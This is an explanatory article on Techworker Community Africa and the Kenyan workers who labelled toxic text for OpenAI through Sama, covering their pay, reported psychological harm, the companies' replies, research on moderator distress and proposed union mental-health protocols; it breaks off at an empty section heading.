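# Techworker Community Africa and the mental health of workers who label toxic content for AI

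## The ChatGPT labelling project and the founding of Techworker Community Africa

Techworker Community Africa (TCA) is an organisation in Nairobi, Kenya, that campaigns for data workers and also sells data services to technology companies. Data workers label, check or filter the material that companies use to train and run AI systems and online platforms, and TCA's leaders have done this work themselves. Two of its founders, Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, spent several months in 2021 and 2022 on a project for OpenAI, which was then building the chatbot ChatGPT. They read descriptions of rape, child abuse and bestiality and sorted them into categories. Both men say the work did them lasting psychological harm, and TCA has made data workers' mental health part of its mission.

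Data labelling means sorting examples into categories so that a model can learn to recognise each category. Content moderation means reviewing what users post on a platform and removing whatever breaks its rules. Many people in Kenya call both jobs content moderation, and Okinyi calls himself a former content moderator for ChatGPT. In an interview with the magazine DING, he said that a social media platform will always need moderators to deal with the new videos, pictures and texts that people make, whereas a labeller is supposed to be teaching the model to regulate itself.

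### Why OpenAI needed people to read toxic text

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words of internet text. The model wrote fluently but also produced violent, sexist and racist remarks, because the internet is full of them. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation (Perrigo, 2023), reported that hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand. OpenAI also had reason to worry because of earlier chatbots such as Tay, which Microsoft took offline within days of its launch in 2016 after it started posting abuse.

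OpenAI responded by building a second AI model solely to detect toxic content, meaning material that shows or describes sexual abuse, violence, self-harm or hate. To train such a detector, people read and label passages, and the model is adjusted until its labels match theirs. It can then estimate how likely a new passage is to belong to each category. OpenAI had two uses for the detector. It could catch the chatbot's toxic replies before they reached users, and it could pick out passages to remove from training text before the next model learned from them. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to both.

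Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed Okinyi and Mathenge for TheWrap in May 2023, described their work as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's description of a separate detector fits the task better. It also explains why the material was so relentless, since a detector for child sexual abuse needs examples of it, and somebody has to confirm that each example is what it appears to be.

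The quality of the labels matters as much as their number. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI built a moderation system that detects sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They attributed its success to several steps, including defining the categories, instructing labellers, checking the labelled data and using a procedure to find rare cases. But instructions don't cover every case. In March 2022 a worker in Nairobi had to label an explicit story that began as a clear rape but later made consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found her question in the project's documents but did not find a reply.

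In the Wall Street Journal podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), the reporter Karen Hao pointed out another limit: OpenAI had done most of its safety work in English. A Kenyan using ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023 was therefore more likely to see the kind of text that Kenyans had worked to filter out.

### The contracts and the pay

OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm, Sama, which employed the labellers. Kenyans often call such a firm a BPO, for business process outsourcing. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. It markets itself as an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. According to Hao, technology companies look to Kenya because it has low wages, high unemployment, good internet connections and an educated workforce that speaks English.

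Most of what the public knows about the contracts comes from Perrigo, who read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees on condition of anonymity. A later profile, TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024), disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, is an investor in Sama, so TIME's conflict of interest would favour Sama.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. Other reports give higher numbers of workers. The Wall Street Journal reported about 50, and *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, Rowe's (2023) report for the Guardian, gives 51. From November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. Some came from the worst parts of the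 internet and AI systems had generated others, according to an OpenAI research paper cited by The Wall Street Journal. At first the workers did not know who the client was.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, between six and nine times what the workers received. Most of the workers on the three teams were agents, the most junior labellers. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Perrigo calculated that agents took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they beat every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could earn up to $2 an hour.

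A Sama spokesperson gave Perrigo different figures, saying that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The spokesperson added that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Mathenge gave the lowest figure, telling TheWrap that the pay was about $1 an hour, and sometimes less.

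TIME's and Sama's figures for the lowest hourly pay differ by only fourteen cents. Their figures for the highest pay may differ because of whether team leaders are counted, though Sama has not confirmed this. By either account, the lowest-paid labellers earned less than $1.52 an hour, then the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi.

The agreement was supposed to last a year, but at $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for only 16,000 hours, which 36 people on nine-hour shifts would work in about ten weeks. Perhaps Sama billed only some of the hours, or the teams were not on the project full time. Perrigo does not explain the difference.

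### How the project ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. Perrigo judged it to be unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some were categorized as "C4", OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Within weeks Sama had cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling. It delivered the last batch of labelled text in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

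The companies gave different accounts of what went wrong. Sama said that the pilot agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering illegal categories only after work had begun. It said its team in East Africa raised concerns and executives stopped the pilot immediately. Sama then dismissed the staff who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI said it had never wanted images in the C4 category and attributed the episode to a miscommunication. It said it could not confirm what the images showed because it had not opened them.

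Sama's managers gave their staff a different reason for dropping OpenAI. Four employees told Perrigo that managers attributed the decision to an exposé TIME had published on 14 February about the conditions in which Sama's staff moderated content for Facebook. Three days after the exposé, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing fits the managers' explanation, but the image pilot took place in the same month, so the dates don't show which of the two led Sama to leave. By August 2023 Sama had given Rowe a third reason, that it had left to concentrate on computer vision, which involves labelling images for machines that need to interpret what they see. It had given the same reason in January 2023 for a much larger withdrawal, when it stopped moderating content altogether. This explanation may simplify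 what people at Sama experienced in early 2022.

At a meeting in late February, human resources staff told the workers that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again. One labeller recalled that the workers replied, "it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to other projects at lower pay, without the explicit-content bonus that had made up nearly 30 per cent of an agent's monthly earnings before commission. One of them, Alex Kairu, went straight from the violence team to labelling pictures of cars. Others lost their jobs. Mathenge told Rowe that he and his colleagues felt they "were left without an income" while dealing with trauma. Sama replied that it had given full notice and offered people a place on another project.

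Neither company paid or received the full $200,000. OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000 over the whole partnership.

### From the labelling team to TCA

Mathenge had worked in customer service in Nairobi before he joined Sama in 2021. He first labelled laser scans of streets for self-driving cars, and when that project finished, Sama moved him to the OpenAI work as a team leader. Okinyi joined after a set of tests and two weeks of training. He was a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, which handled sexual content. The team's labels included child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content. Okinyi told DING that he had been "very excited" to get the job.

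The workers learned what they had helped to make only when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after the labelling stopped. Okinyi and Kairu left Sama at the end of that year. TIME published its investigation in January 2023, and by May Okinyi and Mathenge were talking to reporters under their own names. Mathenge co-founded the African Content Moderators Union on 1 May, according to his Sundance Collab biography, *Richard Mathenge*. In July four former members of the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament. In September TIME put Mathenge on its first list of influential people in AI, and *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (Musau, 2023) introduced him to Kenyan readers as the union's organiser.

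TCA came afterwards, if TIME has the date right. In its September 2024 profile, the magazine wrote that Okinyi had "this year separately founded" the organisation with his own savings, and it distinguished TCA from the union, which he chaired. TCA's own history is undated. Its founders may have worked together under the name before they set up anything formal, but no dated source puts TCA before 2024. This is easy to miss on TCA's website, because *Recent Highlights & Global Press* is largely a collection of 2023 reports about the workers, the union and the petition, which are part of the founders' history rather than a record of TCA's work.

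Accounts also differ on who founded Techworker Community Africa (TCA). Okinyi told DING that he had started the NGO, and Sundance Collab's *Mophat Okinyi* calls him "Founder and CEO". The same site calls Mathenge a co-founder. TCA's own website names five founders: Okinyi, Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. These accounts are compatible if Okinyi took the lead and paid the first bills.

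Techworker Community Africa (TCA) describes its mission as upholding the human rights and "psychological well-being" of tech workers while protecting the internet and AI from harmful material. The NGO offers civic education, training and psychological support. According to TIME, it teaches workers and students their rights, helps them avoid precarious short-term contracts, and argues for better wages and mental-health support. The broader term for this care is psychosocial support, which covers a worker's mental health and social situation and can include counselling, peer support and changes to the work itself.

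TCA is also a business. Techworker Community Africa's *Services* lists image annotation and language work for clients, and TCA's website mentions a third arm, a "worker-supporting DAO" (a decentralised autonomous organisation, which members usually govern through votes recorded on a blockchain). Okinyi argues that outsourcing firms keep too much of what clients pay, and he told DING that TCA was developing a platform through which clients could bring work directly to labellers. The gap between $12.50 and $1.32 makes the plan's appeal understandable. But the teams TCA advertises include content moderators, so if clients hire them, TCA will owe its own workers the protection that its founders say they did not get from Sama.

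TCA's size is hard to establish. Okinyi described it as "4000 plus strong" in CERECK's *AI, digital colonialism & social mobilization in Africa* (2024), an interview with a research centre on the Congo. The interview's introduction gives TCA more than 400 workers, a figure TIME had reported for the union three months earlier. TCA's website uses the larger number for both the size of its community and the biggest team it can supply to a client.

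## What workers say the material did to them, and how the companies reply

The first members of the ChatGPT labelling team to talk about what the work had done to them stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. All four workers Perrigo interviewed for his January 2023 investigation said the work had scarred them mentally. One man read a graphic passage about sexual abuse and afterwards kept seeing the scene. He called it torture and said similar passages came up all week: "By the time it gets to Friday, you are disturbed". Perrigo reported no diagnoses. His interviews also don't show how common such reactions were, because the team had about three dozen members and the four who were willing to talk to a journalist may not have been typical.

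Mathenge and Okinyi gave their names four months later, in Kantrowitz's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (2023), an interview that TheWrap also published. Mathenge, speaking mainly as a team leader, said he had watched his labellers become withdrawn and lose interest in coming to work. He still refused to describe some of the passages. Okinyi said that repeatedly reading explicit text had given him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife saw him change and left him in 2022. He was "still struggling with trauma" at the time of the interview, fourteen months after the labelling ended.

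Mathenge said the team was "very proud" of the work, and Okinyi was glad to see ChatGPT become famous. Their accounts are therefore hard to explain as just a grudge, though by then both men were helping to organise a union and had reason to publicise the harm.

In July 2023 they petitioned Kenya's parliament together with Alex Kairu and Bill Kelvin Mulinya. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, the four wrote on behalf of the labelling team that its members had developed severe mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), paranoia, depression, anxiety, insomnia and sexual dysfunction. PTSD is a diagnosable condition that can follow trauma and involves intrusive memories, avoidance, negative changes in mood and thinking, and heightened alertness. Perrigo's interviewee who kept seeing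 the scene was describing an intrusive memory, but one symptom is not enough for a diagnosis. The petitioners' list covers the whole group, so it doesn't show how many people had each condition or whether a doctor had confirmed it. Perrigo's report doesn't mention insomnia, but Okinyi had mentioned it in May.

In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the labelling "challenging work" and said the company wanted people to do it "humanely and willingly", under its own ethical and wellness standards. The spokesperson did not respond to the claims about illness.

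In September 2024, Sama told TIME that claims of mental health problems or family breakdown "were not brought to our attention during the time of employment". Even if that is accurate, workers may have had problems they didn't report, since people who fear for their jobs have a reason to keep quiet. The bonus for explicit content also suggests that Sama knew the text carried some risk.

### How much they read in a shift

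Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said that it asked for 70. Okinyi has since said in an interview that he could get through more than 700 texts and paragraphs in a day. Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, so the same target could mean very different amounts of reading. Dividing nine hours by each figure, with no allowance for breaks, gives these times:

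| Who gave the figure | Passages per shift | Time for each | Speed needed to read 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama | 70 | 7.7 minutes | 130 words a minute |
| Three workers, lowest figure | 150 | 3.6 minutes | 280 words a minute |
| Three workers, highest figure | 250 | 2.2 minutes | 460 words a minute |
| Okinyi | 700 | 46 seconds | 1,300 words a minute |

Most adults read about 200 to 300 words a minute. At Sama's figure, a labeller could read even a long passage slowly and think about the label. At 250 passages a shift, a labeller could read the short ones comfortably but would have to skim the long ones. Nobody could read 700 long passages in a day, but Okinyi's number is possible if most of his passages were short. He was also a quality analyst, and checking someone else's label may have taken less time than choosing one.

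The size of the project provides a rough check on the number of passages per shift. At Sama's rate of $12.50 an hour, the $150,000 at which OpenAI valued the contracts would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. That comes to about 93,000 passages at 70 per shift, or 200,000 at 150. Perrigo reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands, which fits Sama's figure better. But Sama may have had several people label each passage to catch mistakes, in which case the higher targets would also fit.

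None of these figures shows what share of the passages was graphic. The labellers worked nine hours whatever the pace, but a higher target would have left them less time to stop, and the workers say that this lack of time kept them from counselling.

### The dispute over counselling

Perrigo's four interviewees were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said it was "incorrect" that workers had access only to group sessions, and that they could see "professionally-trained and licensed mental health therapists" at any time, individually or in groups.

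Much of what Sama and the workers say is compatible, because Sama described what it offered and the workers described what they could use in the middle of a shift with a target to meet. They contradict each other about individual sessions and the counsellors' competence. Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor who eventually turned up was "not qualified" and asked basic questions, such as what his name was and how he found the work. Those are ordinary questions for a first meeting and prove little about the counsellor's training. Appointment records and the counsellors' licences would settle both points.

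The petitioners went further, writing that they had received no psychosocial support throughout the contract. That conflicts with what Mathenge, one of the four, had told TheWrap two months earlier, unless they meant that the sessions were too poor to count as support. There is more evidence that support was poor and hard to reach, a complaint that workers in other parts of Sama also made. In CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, workers who had reviewed pictures and videos for Sama called the counselling woefully inadequate, while the company said that "fully-licensed professionals" had provided it.

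OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that Sama offered wellness programmes and individual counselling, that workers could opt out of any task without penalty, that exposure to explicit content would be limited, and that specifically trained workers would handle sensitive material. Mathenge said that his team worked on explicit content for nine hours a day, five days a week, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on exposure. OpenAI told TheWrap that when it asked Sama for more information about working conditions, Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation. OpenAI did not mention in either statement that it had checked the arrangements while the labelling was under way.

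### The diagnoses of Facebook moderators

The public evidence of harm from the ChatGPT project is testimony from a handful of people. Sama's former Facebook moderators also have medical reports, which lawyers for 185 of them filed with Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in December 2024 as part of their suit against Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of the claimants, all volunteers. He classed 81 per cent of those he assessed as having "severe" PTSD, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024).

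*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) draws on the court records and gives the same share, 81 per cent, as "severe or extremely severe". Odongo and other reporters have written that more than 140 people had severe PTSD, but if the percentage is right, the number was about 117 of 144. Kanyanya also diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder, and at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines.

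Kanyanya saw the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he wrote that many cried during the sessions and appeared to be traumatised again by talking about what they had seen. "Severe" and "extremely severe" sound like score ranges from a questionnaire, but none of these reports identifies a questionnaire.

This evidence calls for caution because each claimant was seeking 50 million Kenyan shillings for mental distress, and their own lawyers filed the reports. Kanyanya had no control group, such as Sama employees who labelled harmless pictures, and the press accounts mention no records of the moderators' health before they joined. Some had other sources of trauma. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, described an Ethiopian moderator, under the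 pseudonym Wabe, who had survived prison and torture in his own country. In January 2022 he was reviewing a video of a massacre when he recognised friends from home among the victims. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused.

The claimants were not a random sample, but this matters less because the workforce was small. Sama made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023. If the claimants all came from that group, the 117 severe cases would be 45 per cent of it, even if every moderator Kanyanya did not assess was well. Some claimants may have left earlier, which would lower the share.

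The best evidence that the work caused the symptoms is what the symptoms were about. Kanyanya concluded that Facebook moderation was the primary cause, and the claimants reported flashbacks and nightmares about posts they had reviewed. Four developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing decomposing bodies. Losing a job could explain a moderator's depression, but not a nightmare about a particular post. This supports a link in individual cases. Martha Dark of Foxglove, the British non-profit backing the lawsuit, told Stockwell that the work inflicts lifelong PTSD on "almost everyone who moderates" Facebook, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that broad.

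Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the litigation. It said its contracts with outsourcing firms set out expectations about counselling, training and pay, and that moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white. In November 2026, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, wanted compensation for the workers.

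### Distress among other African moderators

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa and interviewed 15 of them. More than half had moderated for TikTok, so they had no claim in the case against Meta. The moderators averaged 21.9 on a ten-question measure of psychological distress over the past week, compared with 9.9 in the general population. A score above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, but the measure does not diagnose PTSD.

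Of the 49 former Meta moderators, 38 (78 per cent) scored in the moderate-to-severe range or higher, as did 16 of the 34 former TikTok moderators and 14 of the 44 current ones. An earlier survey of 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas found an average score of 10.7. The higher scores in the African sample may partly be due to its large number of former moderators, but even the current TikTok moderators averaged 17.2.

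The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, so the sample was not random. People in distress may be more likely to join such a group or to answer a survey about mental health. Former moderators helped run the study, which gave the researchers access and insight but also a stake in the subject.

Abdelkadir and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates how distress varies with one factor while holding the others constant. Distress rose with the frequency of exposure to harmful content, and people exposed several times a day scored about 5.4 points higher than those rarely exposed. Former moderators scored 3.7 points higher than current ones, and those who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. The number of months since leaving made no measurable difference, so the survey provides no evidence that time away from the work is enough for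 people to recover.

These are all associations. Exposure may cause distress, but distressed people may also remember more exposure. Moderators in the worst mental health may be the most likely to leave, and illness may keep them from finding another job. If unemployment itself adds to distress, it may have done so for the ChatGPT team too, because some of its members lost their jobs when the project ended.

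Moderators also described other pressures in the interviews: job descriptions that had mentioned customer service or translation, expired work permits, and confidentiality agreements that stopped them from talking about the job. The ChatGPT petitioners similarly said that their contracts did not sufficiently describe the work. When a job combines bad conditions with disturbing material, it is hard to say how much of the harm comes from each.

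### Labelling text and labelling images

Sama's Facebook moderators and ChatGPT labellers worked in the same city and dealt with many of the same subjects, but the material was different. Moderators watched real violence, and Wabe had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each item. Odongo reported that the limit later fell from 70 seconds to 50. The labellers read descriptions, some fictional or machine-generated, and had at least two minutes for each, according to the three workers' figures. The petitioners wrote of "reading and viewing" material, but the ChatGPT contracts were for text.

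Reading can still disturb people. A labeller has to work out who is doing what to whom, and whether they consented, before choosing a category. The man who told Perrigo about his recurring visions blamed "thinking through that picture". Faith Nafula Atsango, a counselling psychologist whom Odongo interviewed, attributes moderators' symptoms to secondary traumatic stress, which is similar to the reaction of people who have experienced violence directly. Therapists can develop it from listening to their patients, so it doesn't depend on seeing images. Text may well do less harm than video, but neither Kanyanya's assessments nor the survey compared the two.

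There is less research that includes AI labellers. For *Digital chains, mental strains*, Chukunzira interviewed moderators and AI data labellers in Nairobi and described anxiety, burnout and trauma. Chukunzira links these problems to graphic content without adequate counselling, and to irregular income, isolation and control by algorithms. Interviews like these can show what workers find hard about the job, but not how many become ill.

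Individual labellers have described symptoms close to those in the petition. Michael Geoffrey Asia, whose story appears in 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic video, then worked a second job writing sexual messages to strangers under invented identities. He developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties. Naftali Wambalo, who sorted violent and sexual material at Sama to train AI to recognise it, told CBS News that the work had hurt his marriage. Both accounts concern AI training, but the material included video, and Asia's second job may have contributed to his symptoms.

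Ephantus Kanyugi had to outline wounds in crime-scene photographs. He told Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, that he received no mental health support, and he blamed labellers' anxiety and depression on extreme working hours. Kanyugi and Asia are officers of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group that campaigns for better conditions. Scale AI, whose subsidiary Remotasks employed many Kenyan labellers as freelancers, told Rojas it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them abandon a task and offers an anonymous hotline. OpenAI said it has strict rules for its subcontractors on workplace safety and fair pay, and takes action when they break them.

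## The care demanded during and after the work

Techworker Community Africa (TCA) asks for mental health care only in general terms. It writes on its website that workers in AI and content moderation deserve to feel "safe, informed, and supported in their roles". In its *FAQs*, TCA demands mental health support, better working conditions, fair pay and stronger legal protection. It also wants technology companies to accept responsibility for the well-being of the people who keep their platforms safe.

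Okinyi was slightly more specific in an interview, saying that people who train AI models are at risk if they have no access to "professional psychiatrists". Psychiatrists are doctors who can diagnose illness and prescribe medicine, so this goes beyond the counselling that Sama says it offered. Psychiatric care would also be harder to provide, since TCA points out that mental health care in Africa is often scarce or stigmatised. Okinyi also wants AI companies to be open about who does their data work. The ChatGPT labellers did not know at first that OpenAI was the client, so they could hardly have complained to it about their counselling.

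TCA doesn't appear to have published a counselling standard. Its public statements don't specify how many sessions a worker should get, who should choose the therapist or how long care should last after the job ends. Its website also doesn't describe the psychological support its NGO offers.

Data workers from Kenya and Germany drew up a fuller list of demands at a meeting in Nairobi that the German NGO SUPERRR Lab helped organise. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* calls for 24-hour access to independent, registered clinicians for everyone who deals with disturbing content, and support on request after they leave the job. It also calls for employers to assess how well each person tolerates extreme material, before and throughout the job. The list explicitly covers data labellers. TCA names SUPERRR Lab as a supporter, and founders of the African Content Moderators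 Union took part in the meeting, but SUPERRR Lab does not mention TCA, Okinyi or Mathenge.

### The eight protocols and the survey behind them

The most detailed standard comes from the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which is backed by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. In June 2025 the alliance called on companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt eight "protocols" throughout their supply chains. According to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025), unions from nine countries helped shape the protocols and ratified them. htxt.co.za's *Content moderators from across the globe have formed a union* lists nine countries, including Kenya.

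Four of the protocols deal directly with health: limits on exposure, productivity targets, training, and counselling during and after the job. The others call for stable jobs at living wages, elected health and safety committees, protection for migrant workers, and the right to organise.

UNI does not mention TCA in either the announcement or the protocols. Okinyi told CERECK in December 2024 that he chaired the African Content Moderators Union and worked with the Communication Workers Union of Kenya in collaboration with UNI. He may therefore have had some influence on the protocols, but this doesn't show that he or TCA helped write them.

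UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* sets out the protocols and the research behind them, a survey of 206 moderators around the world and interviews with more than forty workers in six countries. In the survey, 80.7 per cent said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health. UNI does not explain how it found the respondents or how many came from each country. It also campaigns for the measures it was studying, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to answer. The figure doesn't show how many workers were ill or which measures would help. The interviews are more useful for judging the measures, because workers explained why existing protections had failed them.

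### Limits on exposure and pace

The alliance wants to limit each worker's time on egregious content, its term for the most disturbing material, to one hour a day or five hours a week. Workers would rotate to milder tasks and could ask to leave a queue without penalty. Some managers do the opposite. One moderator told UNI that a team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to a single worker, believing that person was the best at it.

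Under the cap, the ChatGPT project would have needed more time or more labellers. OpenAI's money would have bought about 12,000 hours of work. If all those hours had involved egregious text, 36 labellers each working five hours a week would have needed 67 weeks. To finish in the roughly 20 weeks that the labelling lasted, Sama would have needed 120 labellers, with the same amount of reading spread among them.

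Whether spreading the work reduces harm depends on how distress rises with exposure. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. People who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the ten-question distress measure than those who saw it weekly or monthly. People who saw it even less often scored hardly any better than the weekly or monthly group. These results support spreading the work, but they also suggest a weakness in the protocol, because an hour a day is still daily exposure. The survey measured how often people saw the material, not for how long, so one hour may be far safer than nine. Days without the material might help more than short daily exposure, but the survey did not test that.

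The alliance also wants companies to blur images, turn them grey or show only excerpts. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making moderators less efficient. But workers told UNI that they switched blurring off because they could not see enough detail to label images precisely, and their scores fell. A former TikTok moderator made the same complaint to Abdelkadir and colleagues about a tool that greys out parts of an image. Blurring may work for simple decisions but not when a client wants detailed labels.

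It would not help people who label text, since they have to read the words to classify them. Some moderators suggested that AI could sort the queue by category, so that they at least knew what was coming, and that it could handle the worst items by itself. But building such a filter requires people like the ChatGPT team to label toxic content.

Opting out can cost workers money, so a right to refuse is of little use unless their pay stays the same. Two moderators told UNI that they could switch off egregious content on their platform, but then received few or no tasks, and no pay for that time. For Sama's labellers, moving to milder work meant losing the explicit-content bonus.

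The demand to abolish productivity targets for egregious content addresses both the pace that Sama's labellers described and the bonuses that made up as much as half of some moderators' pay in UNI's research. Managers could still apply pressure in other ways if item quotas were banned. Bogale (a pseudonym), an Ethiopian moderator for TikTok, told Abdelkadir and colleagues about refreshing an empty queue for the rest of the hour, because managers also tracked how much of the time moderators were using the system. The ban would also have to cover contractors, because they can set their own targets, as Sama did, even if the client sets none.

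### Training

Under the protocols, job descriptions would state plainly that the work involves harmful material. Moderators would receive paid training in psychological health and safety before they saw any such material, and again every year. Supervisors would have to complete a course on trauma within two weeks of starting. Current training can leave people unprepared. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that the practice videos "were not violent".

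In UNI's survey, complaints about mental health were half as common among workers who said they had been adequately trained. An employer that trains people well may also treat them well in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, which offered them a resilience programme during paid hours. The sessions taught skills such as calming the nervous system, and 80 to 90 per cent of staff attended. Secondary traumatic stress, the programme's main target, did not rise significantly between the moderators' first three months and their second year. Burnout and resilience got slightly worse. These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and only 131 people had scores from the final stage. The others may have left because they were struggling. TaskUs also employs the researchers.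 It screens applicants psychologically, so its moderators may cope better than most.

A resilience course does not reduce the amount of disturbing material workers see. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, complains in *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers* (2025) that moderators receive only cursory "resilience training" while executives make fortunes.

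Evidence supports changing both the work and how people cope with it. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest data labellers or support staff whose jobs did not routinely involve graphic material. About 26 per cent of the moderators in each sample had probable PTSD. In the American group, trained interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than those of the other workers. The medical reports on Sama's moderators include no such comparison. Negative thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidance were all associated with worse PTSD and depression, and a poorer workplace culture was associated with worse depression. *I've Seen Enough* recommends limits on daily exposure, supportive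 teams and training in coping skills.

### Counsellors whom workers can trust

All 15 moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their companies' wellness programmes unhelpful and complained about a lack of confidentiality. Some had heard of private conversations reaching managers. Kidan, another Ethiopian moderator, who used a pseudonym, said a therapist had asked for "the worst part" of a disturbing image, which meant imagining it again. A moderator told UNI that the therapist was there only to assess whether workers were still fit for the job.

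The alliance therefore wants the company to pay for licensed therapists with trauma expertise, who would work through the union or under its joint management. Workers would see them during paid hours, and confidentiality agreements could not stop workers from talking about their own health. This should reduce the fear that a counsellor will report to the company, though some workers may be just as unwilling to confide in a service their union helps run.

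In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower well-being, although distress may itself make people more suspicious. Those who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma but were not significantly less distressed. This comparison can understate the benefit of counselling, because people in the worst state may be the most likely to seek help, and only a trial could establish how well it works. Forty per cent of the moderators thought the service had improved their mental health, and 61 per cent said it made them feel valued or heard.

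Some moderators avoid counsellors for reasons unrelated to their employer. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reviews earlier studies in which moderators feared traumatising the counsellor or preferred not to revisit what they had seen. In one of those studies, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, but using mental health services was not. This gives some support to the alliance's demand for peer groups that meet at least once a month.

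The protocols also set a modest minimum of 45 minutes of individual counselling a month. Tanisha, a pseudonymous TikTok moderator from Nigeria, calculated that two therapists served more than 200 people on a shift and could each see 21 a day, for 20 minutes at a time. Over a month with 21 working days, that comes to nearly 90 minutes per worker, about twice the alliance's minimum. An employer could therefore meet the standard with its existing therapists, whom its workers distrust. Forty-five minutes a month is also not much for someone with PTSD, whose treatment usually involves weekly sessions.

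Round-the-clock help is meant for people who work at night or whose symptoms appear at home. Its value depends on the support callers receive, and workers in Context's *Bosses see us as machines* said that employers' psychological support consisted of advice to count numbers or do breathing exercises. Stigma may also stop people from calling. In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, Malgwi writes that people with PTSD in many African cultures may fear being called weak, or even possessed, if they seek professional help.

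Even a good therapist cannot fix problems with the job itself. Badru, a TikTok moderator whose work permit had expired, asked, "Who will deal with my problem?" Another moderator's therapist had reported concerns to the head of the wellness department and was still waiting for an answer. The alliance's elected health and safety committees could take up such complaints, which is one reason the protocols on counselling depend on the protocols on workers' rights.

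### Support after the contract ends

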